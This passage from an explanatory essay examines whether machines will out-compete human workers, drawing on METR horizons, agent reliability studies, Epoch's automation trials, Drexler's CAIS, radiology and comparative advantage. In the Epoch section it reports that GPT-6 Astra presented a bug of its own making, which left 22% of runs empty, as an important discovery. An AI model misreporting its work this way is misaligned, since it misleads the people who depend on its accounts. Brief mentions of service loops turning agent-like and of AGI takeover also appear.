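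For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is how long the task would take a person, and the agent is typically several times faster when it succeeds. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

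Few employers want a worker who succeeds half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. How much shorter depends on how steeply the curve falls. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^b. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1.

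Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of tasks that take a person 16 hours and 80% of tasks that take one fifth as long, or 3 hours and 12 minutes. If its odds of success are inversely proportional to task length raised to the power b, then 5^b = 4, so b is about 0.86. On the same curve, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks about 207 times shorter than the 16-hour ones, which would take a person less than five minutes.

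That last figure depends on the curve holding at 99% reliability, where nobody has tested it properly. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If so, the agent in the example would reach a 99% horizon of 16 hours after between seven and eight more doublings.

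In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. If the agent can do most of the longest tasks, there are few or no tasks near that length, and a small change in the fitted curve moves the estimate by many hours.

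METR's figures also can't show whether machines are more reliable than people. For most tasks, METR averages only the times of the people who succeeded. An 80% horizon of three hours therefore means that a machine succeeds about 80% of the time at tasks that take successful professionals about three hours, but the professionals' own success rate might be higher or lower than 80%. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

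### Would the machine succeed again tomorrow?

An employer can work around an agent that always fails at the same tasks by giving them to somebody else. An agent that fails at random is much harder to manage, even if its average score is the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. The team, which includes Arvind Narayanan as well as Sayash Kapoor, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

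- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, data arrives in another format or someone words the instructions differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as those against unauthorised changes, and how much harm follows.

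The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service clerk, changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because others had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time.

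Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

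This finding is less damaging to step 2 than it first appears, because of how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its results never vary. If a new model raises the number of successes from none to four, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36 even though it is better at the task.

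The researchers did this to keep reliability independent of capability. But when the LessWrong writer says a machine does a task "more reliably than a human", getting the task done is surely part of the meaning. Machines can improve a great deal in that sense without becoming more consistent, and the owner still lacks an agent that can work without supervision.

Some results on programming are more encouraging. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures, so the model must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. On well-defined programming work, then, the best models can now do consistently almost everything they can do at all.

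Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and that they tested only one software set-up on each. They also relied on an AI judge to assess safety. For step 2, it matters more that they tested no people. A human clerk might also give different answers if five customers brought the same awkward refund on five different days and each explained it differently.

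US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and they require critical flight software to behave the same way every time. No general-purpose model comes close to this standard. The best evidence that machines are reliable comes from narrow systems such as flight software and calculators, while the best evidence that they can do almost anything comes from general-purpose models. For the LessWrong writer's claim to hold, machines must collectively have both qualities, though no single machine has to have both.

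### How errors add up

Small differences in reliability matter more in long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the whole job has about a 36% chance (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the whole job has about an 82% chance.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
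| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to people, who make mistakes but still build bridges, largely because they notice and fix their errors. If a worker makes an error in 5% of steps but catches and fixes four out of five, only 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, the same as if the worker had made 80% fewer errors. The chance of finishing a 20-step job then rises from 36% to 82%.

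Agents have been weak at checking their own work. Mazeika and colleagues found that this caused many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, especially in architecture and game development, where checking means looking at a building from several angles or playing the game. In July, the Center for AI Safety added a critic to try to fix this, and it improved the results.

Errors are also correlated. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against simply multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because those agents tend to fail together. This can make a chain of steps more reliable than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where one misunderstanding ruins either all 20 steps or none, the job succeeds 95% of the time. But correlated errors make checking less effective. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors will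 both miss the same one only 0.25% of the time, while two copies of a model with the same blind spot will miss the same errors, so together they still miss 5%.

The evidence on whether AI fails more often at longer tasks is mixed. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that AI was more likely to fail than succeed at work involving multiple steps, creativity or precision. METR also found that success rates fall as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. If accumulated errors were the main problem, the longest projects would have had the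 lowest success rates. It seems that agents more often fail because they lack a particular ability that extra care can't supply.

### Physical work

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, where purpose-built machines such as Littman's robot arms have outperformed people the longest. Replacing the rest of the workforce would require robots that can switch between jobs, and these are starting to appear. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

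This was a proof of concept. Its 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. If the failures are independent, the robot will pack a box of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time. A supervisor would probably reprimand a worker who got one part in 25 wrong, but a fair comparison requires the error rate of the people on the same line.

General-purpose language models do worse, although it is striking that they can control a robot at all. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The simulator also leaves out problems that real robots face, such as greasy parts and worn grippers. Moravec's paradox still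 seems to hold, since Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month.

### How fast is the gap closing?

As of December 2026, machines are already more reliable than people at many tasks with exact rules or quick, dependable checks, and at some that require expert judgement, such as diagnosing difficult cases. They are not more reliable at most of the freelance projects that researchers have tested, or at flexible physical work. Much office work falls in between, with AI doing most but not all of what an employer wants.

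Epoch AI's staff have tried to automate their own jobs. In February 2026, one of them tested AI on his own work, and it failed every task. In a larger test in October, the organisation gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee.

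That still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

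These tests slightly understate what AI can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the results because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI masters it, AI will keep failing the test even as it masters more tasks.

Scores on other benchmarks vary widely. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on tasks from banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose difficult work in the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. Each score depends on who picked the tasks and why, so neither measures the share of human work that machines can do.

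Change over time on a single test is more informative, and it has been fast. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their games at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a smaller gain at operating ordinary computer programs. The new model succeeded at 72.6% of the tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes each for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

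The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose by a factor of 6.3 in about eight months, and another rise of that size would take it to 100% by March 2027. But the last projects are presumably the hardest, so it is safer to extend the trend in the odds of success, which improved about sevenfold, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5. Even at this slower pace, AI would match the professional on about 58% of projects in March 2027 and 91% that November. Both projections rest on just two scores, and the larger budgets in July make the trend look steeper than it was.

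## Does a better machine for each task add up to a replacement for people?

Even if someone could build a more reliable machine for every task, employers might still need people. Step 3 of the argument is that the machines together can replace people, but *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* leaves this step unstated.

Let B(m, t) mean that machine m does task t more reliably than a person. Step 2 then becomes

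∀t ∃m B(m, t)

or "for every task, there is a machine that does it better". The machine can be a different one each time. A single machine that could stand in for a person everywhere would have to satisfy

∃m ∀t B(m, t)

or "there is a machine that does every task better". If such a machine exists, step 2 is true, but step 2 can be true without it. Every lock in a city has a key, and it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift.

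A defender of the argument can reply that replacing people doesn't require a single machine that does everything, only a large enough collection of specialized ones. This is partly right. If every task has a better machine, then there is a list that pairs each task with such a machine. In symbols, ∃f ∀t B(f(t), t), where f(t) is the machine listed for task t. But the existence of a correct list doesn't mean that anybody has it. The machines are also of no use until something works out which task a situation presents and selects the right machine.

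### The work between the tasks

When a patient arrives at a hospital with chest pain, someone has to divide the problem into separate tasks: a blood test, a scan, choosing drugs and finding a bed for the night. Someone also has to decide which scan to do, how urgently, what to look for, and what to do when the scan and the blood test give conflicting results. A good nurse may notice that the patient can't read the labels on her tablets, even if nobody asked the nurse to check.

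Combining the results can fail even when every part works. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave the force of the thrusters in imperial units and another team's software expected metric ones. Each program did its own calculation properly, so making either one more reliable would not have prevented the loss.

The LessWrong writer could answer that dividing up work, specifying it and joining the results are also tasks, so "any task or behaviour" covers them. Step 3 would then follow, because there would be a better machine for the coordinating too. But step 2 would be much harder to defend, because its best evidence comes from arithmetic, chess and mathematical proof, where somebody has already stated the problem. Noticing an unlisted problem isn't a task in the sense used here, because nobody has stated a goal. If "task" has a narrow meaning,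 step 2 may well come true soon, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. Step 3 does follow on the broad meaning, but nobody has built all the machines that step 2 would then require.

### When is a purpose-built machine worth building?

Cost may also keep specialized machines from fully replacing people, even if a better machine could be built for every task. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 to develop and saves $5 each time it does its task in place of a person. It would pay for itself after 100,000 uses. If the task comes up 2,000 times a year, that would take 50 years, so a rational designer would leave the task to a person even though the machine would do it better.

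How much work this leaves for people depends on how common each task is. Imagine an economy with 100,000 kinds of task. Over a machine's lifetime, the most common task comes up a million times, the next half a million times, the one after that a third of a million times, and so on. The frequencies of English words roughly follow this pattern. Only the ten most common tasks come up at least 100,000 times, and they account for about 24% of all the work. Purpose-built machines do those ten tasks, and people do the rest of the work, which is spread over the other 99,990 kinds of task.

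A general-purpose model changes the result. Adapting it to a new task may take only some written instructions, a few examples and a quick test. If that costs $50 and each use still saves $5, ten uses recover the cost. In the imaginary economy, even the rarest task comes up ten times, so the model at least breaks even on every task. Training the model is expensive, but the developer can spread that cost across all customers and tasks.

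The model's mistakes can wipe out the $5 saving, though. If the model fails one time in ten and each failure costs $60 to fix, failures cost $6 per use on average. That leaves an average loss of $1 per use, however often the task comes up. This is why the reliability figures matter so much to the economics, and a cheap model that does most things fairly well can still be a bad buy.

The most serious competitor for a human generalist is therefore another generalist. The phrase "purpose-built" obscures this, as does the idea that humans lose because they were never optimised for anything. The AI systems that beat champion debaters and top the Remote Labor Index, for example, are general-purpose models. Such models can also write a small specialised program when a task needs one, so cheap general-purpose models make specialised programs cheaper too.

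The quantifier objection is weaker against a general-purpose model, because a single system that can attempt nearly everything could be the one machine in the second formula. Whether it qualifies must be tested, and it doesn't yet outperform people on most freelance projects or most flexible physical work.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

Machines might together cover every task without any single machine doing them all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a way to do this called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation, which could become far better than any human translator's work while remaining a safe and limited service. Such a service differs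 from an agent that pursues open-ended goals for as long as it exists.

The services are comprehensive because one of them develops new services whenever a task comes up that the existing ones can't handle. As long as a missing machine can be built quickly, nobody needs to own a complete set of machines in advance, or a list that matches machines to tasks. Automated development would also lower the $500,000 cost, which would make specialists worthwhile for much rarer tasks. For Drexler, general intelligence is this ability to keep developing new capabilities, and it belongs to the whole system. Agents are just one kind of product the system can supply.

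This is the best available case for step 3, but it supports the argument less than a defender might want. In Drexler's account, concrete human goals guide the development of services. He also expects that asking people for advice will often be economical, and he thinks their oversight of design work adds value. Even if services took over every task, people could still decide which tasks were worth doing.

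One objection is that customers will prefer agents, which spare them the work of commissioning separate services and passing results from one to the next. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a similar argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Events since then favour Branwen on this point. The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index, for instance, work out the intermediate steps of a project on their own.

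Drexler can reasonably reply that a project with a brief, a budget and a deadline is still bounded. He asks readers to look at the services AI systems provide rather than how engineers implement them, so one broad model that does a thousand separate jobs can count as a thousand services. His prediction about engineering has held up less well. He thought that broad capabilities are best built by combining well-focused ones, but the broadest so far have come from single large models trained on an enormous variety of material.

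Another worry is that a system of bounded services might start to behave like an agent. If one service proposes tasks, another carries them out and a third uses the results to propose more, the loop may never stop, even though no service in it has an open-ended goal. Drexler argues that a system of many agents is structurally different from a single agent, but concedes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

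The remaining objections concern safety. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services might be easier to control than agents but warns that malicious people may misuse them. Drexler agrees that services could empower bad actors and help someone build a dangerous agent. These are serious problems for CAIS as a plan for a safe future, but they don't weaken step 3, because services have to be very capable before anyone can do much harm with them.

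### Jobs are bundles of tasks

Employers hire people for jobs, and most jobs contain many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. The history of automation mostly fits this. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator, whose job consisted almost entirely of one task.

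Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the standard test case. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outdo them. He has since withdrawn the prediction, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). By 2025, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

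The Mayo Clinic is a single, unusually successful employer, but other figures point the same way. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) reports that demand for radiologists rose 26% over the decade and that nearly all of them use AI daily. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) puts their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, which doesn't suggest a surplus. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, a frequently repeated figure that is less relevant. Technologists operate the scanners, so a shortage of them doesn't show whether AI can replace the doctors who read the scans.

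Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than interpret images. A 2013 study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent 36% of their time on interpretation and the rest on work such as carrying out procedures, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all of the interpreting and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many patients. A hospital with a steady number of patients could then dismiss 36% of its radiologists, but one whose patient numbers grew by more than 56% would have to hire more.

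AI has not taken over all the interpreting, however, so radiology can't yet show what happens to a profession after machines master its central task. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu warns that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's errors.

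Machines can take over a large share of the work without anybody losing a job. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, which involved about 106,000 women, compared this with a system in which AI scored each image for risk. A radiologist still read every image, but most images no longer went to a second radiologist. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the clinics found 29% more cancers. In the final results, published in January 2026, women screened with AI were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings than women screened the usual way.

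Tesla's experience in 2018 shows that a list of tasks can leave out the work of checking whether each task is needed. The company had tried to build its Model 3 car on heavily automated lines, and it badly missed its production targets. One robot was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told investors that it kept failing to pick them up and that human hands were far better at handling fluff. Tesla's engineers then checked what the mats were for and learned that they were meant to reduce noise. Microphones in the car detected no difference without them, so Tesla scrapped both the mats and the robot. Even a perfect mat-laying robot would have been useless, and improving the robot would not have revealed that.

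Tesla also removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up another assembly line, with more manual work, in a tent. By the end of June it was making 5,000 Model 3s a week, the rate it had originally promised for the end of 2017. Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and added, "Humans are underrated." The robots of 2018 are poor evidence about what robots can pick up today, but a modern factory can still contain pointless tasks, and somebody has to look for them.

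Programming is a better test of current AI, because it is one of the things models do best. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

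The 88% figure counts changes, not hours. A programmer who types one sentence of instructions has steered a change, and so has one who spends all afternoon rewriting it. The figure shows that people are still involved nearly everywhere, but not how much work they do. Their work can still limit the pace. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the new bottleneck. If reviewing code and deciding what to build take up half of a project's time, even instant programming can only double its speed.

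InfoQ describes a proposed change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night, faster than any human reviewer could work. The team says that nobody has a complete mental model of the code any more. People can keep approving a machine's work long after they can no longer check it, so the number of human approvals may be the last measure to decline.

The economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes thinks most jobs are reasonably safe unless AI makes a "quantum leap" to something like artificial general intelligence. That condition is important because a general-purpose model can improve at many of a job's tasks at once. When each task needs its own machine, tasks are automated one at a time, and workers can move to the ones that are left. Lift operators lost their jobs because they had only one task, and a worker with twenty tasks is in much the same position if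 one model learns all twenty.

### Does adding a person make an AI worse?

People who steer and check an AI are worth having only if they do more good than harm. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite chess and medical diagnosis as evidence that such people do harm.

In principle, adding a person needn't make anything worse, because the person can accept every answer the AI gives. The harm comes from overruling it at the wrong time. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *r* of its right ones. The pair does better than the AI alone only if

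(1 − a) × f > a × r

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person reviewing its answers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils 2% of its correct answers would raise 90% accuracy to 93.2%, but would lower 99% accuracy to 97.5%, even though they are just as good at the job in both cases.

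Chess has probably been through this change. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which people and programs could team up however they liked, beating grandmasters who also had computers. In a similar event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Programs have since become far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs and take days over a move, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. This suggests that skilled people add very little. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a team plays worse than the AI alone, but a player who knows when to leave the program alone loses nothing.

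The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

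That average combines two opposite results. Where the AI was better than people, adding people made the outcome worse by 0.54 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved the outcome by 0.46. Two experiments in the meta-analysis show this pattern, and so does a 2024 trial in JAMA Network Open. In that trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose, and half of the doctors had help from OpenAI's GPT-4.

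| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing difficult cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people lose the ability to supervise an AI at about the time it becomes better than they are at the task, which weakens the hope that human oversight will make up for the AI's mistakes.

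These results give Yudkowsky and Soares limited support, because most of the experiments tested only one arrangement, in which an AI gave advice on a question and a person made the final choice. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such work. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current model.

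Dividing cases between radiologists and AI may work better than having both read each one. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists often made poor use of AI predictions, giving them too little weight and treating them as independent of their own opinions. They concluded that a hospital should usually send a case to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both. The MASAI trial used a compromise in which the AI determined how many radiologists read each image. The trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist helped.

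More recent medical studies are mixed. In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients' care, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so this time the doctors' involvement made no detectable difference to GPT-4's performance.

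In a 2026 Nature Medicine study, Andrew Bean and colleagues found a much bigger loss among the general public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the AI models were given the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The participants often left out important details and didn't always pick up a model's right suggestion.

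The models scored 94.9% alone because doctors had already written down the symptoms, chosen what to include and decided what would count as a correct answer. Although people appear to have made the AI worse here, a hospital couldn't fix that by leaving out the patient, who is the only one who knows where it hurts. In every "AI alone" test in these experiments, from hotel reviews to diagnosis, somebody had turned a situation into a task before the AI began, and none of the experiments measured how well an AI would have done that part.

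## If machines are better at everything, is there still paid work for people?

If machines become better than people at every task, including noticing which tasks need doing, then according to steps 4 and 5 of the argument, rational selectors will choose the machines and people will lose the competition. Economists have a standard reply, which David Ricardo worked out in 1817 for trade between countries. An employer who gives a job to the best worker loses whatever else that worker could have done in that time, so the employer can do better by giving the job to a worse worker.

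### Absolute and comparative advantage

Suppose an hour of AI computing yields either 100 units of research or 50 units of care, such as looking after hospital patients. An hour of human work yields 1 unit of research or 5 of care. The AI has an absolute advantage in both, meaning it produces more of each per hour.

The AI gives up 2 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only 0.2. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, which means they give up less of other output to provide it.

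A hospital that has ten hours of computing a day and needs 50 units of care could have its AI provide the care in one hour and produce 900 units of research in the other nine. If it hires people for ten hours to provide the care, the AI can spend all ten hours on research and produce 1,000 units. If those people did research instead, the total would be only 910 units. So a rational manager with limited computing hires people to provide care, even though the AI does it ten times better. This contradicts step 4 as the LessWrong writer states it.

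The economics blogger Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his own time is better spent on deals. AI has limited computing power, just as the venture capitalist has limited time, and people don't need computing power to work. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have plentiful, well-paid jobs. When he reposted the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had called this possible, not certain, and that it depends on limits that hold back AI but not people.

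### The ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

In the hospital example, the price of computing caps the carer's wage. She provides 5 units of care an hour and the AI provides 50, so a tenth of an hour of computing can replace an hour of her work. If computing costs *c* dollars an hour, nobody will pay her more than a tenth of *c* for an hour of care. That ceiling is $20 when computing costs $200 an hour and $1 when it costs $10. Her comparative advantage is the same at both prices, since the AI still gives up 2 units of research for each unit of care, so she still has a job, but the wage may be too low to live on.

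Whether cheaper computing makes her poorer depends on what she wants to buy. When the price of computing falls from $200 an hour to $10, her wage ceiling falls from $20 an hour to $1, but the price of AI care also falls, from $4 a unit to 20 cents. An hour's wage at the ceiling still buys 5 units of care, or 10 units of research, which is ten times as much research as she could do herself in that hour. The same holds for anything made with computing alone: she can still buy as much of it as before. The danger comes from things that stay expensive. If food and a room cost $40 a day, eight hours' work at $20 an hour pays for them four times over, but at $1 an hour it pays for only a fifth of them.

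The most a carer could earn also falls as AI improves. If an hour of computing yielded 500 units of care instead of 50, that maximum would drop from 10% of *c* to 1%.

Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI. The hospital example, for instance, assumes that a worse worker can always make up the difference by working longer. This matters in Smith's own illustration, where an AI creates $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment as a doctor and a human doctor creates $200. The same computing power would create $2,000 in electrical engineering, so nobody uses it for medicine and the human doctor keeps her job.

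If the price of that computing falls to $500, a patient who pays it is $500 better off after seeing the AI, but only $200 better off after seeing a human doctor who charges nothing. The patient needs one good diagnosis and can't get it by combining five poor ones, so the patient won't hire the doctor at any wage.

### What happens to the price of computing?

Much of the disagreement is therefore about *c*. Smith argues that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant. In his view, more AI makes society richer, which leads it to find more valuable uses for AI, and those uses raise the price of AI. He also expects chips to stay scarce, citing Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

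The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this is only half of what economics teaches. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, including starting companies. Two well-tested principles give opposite predictions about its price:

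- When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour stays valuable. If AGI is a kind of labour, its price stays high, and human wages can too.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and learn to make it more cheaply. If AGI is a product, its price falls, and human wages fall with it.

The price at any moment depends on whether demand or supply is growing faster. Byrnes argues that anyone who takes both principles seriously must expect each to drive the other, with the economy growing by far more than 100% a year. That violates a third principle, that economies don't grow nearly that fast. He calls this a trilemma and would give up the third principle. But he mainly expects AGI to take over, which would make the question of wages moot.

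Byrnes guesses that the computing and electricity needed to match a person will cost well under $0.10 an hour. If so, and if the AI were only as productive as the person, the person's wage could not exceed ten cents an hour. Today's systems can cost much more. Testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each Remote Labor Index project, or about $13 for every hour the median project took a professional.

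The history of computing costs partly supports both sides. In *Discussion*, a response to one of the economic models described below, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The kinds of chips that run AI kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Software has improved much faster. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. So AI work can become much cheaper even if chips don't, at least until algorithms reach their own limits.

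The principle that labour stays valuable is also weaker protection for people than it seems, because AGI would be labour too. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines an economy with 100 AIs for every person, where unemployment could be 1% even if every human were out of work.

### Two models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages would change as AI took over more tasks. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. At any time, machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount of computing, and only people can do the rest. Doing more of one task is worth little without more of the others. In any automated task, a unit of capital, such as computers and robots, produces as much as a unit of labour.

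Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, moderate complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and productivity set to 1, Korinek and Suh's formula for output per worker becomes

Y = 1 / (Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²)

and the wage is [Y(1 − Φ)]². Both formulas hold until machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks. After that, output stays at 11 and the wage at 1.

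| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

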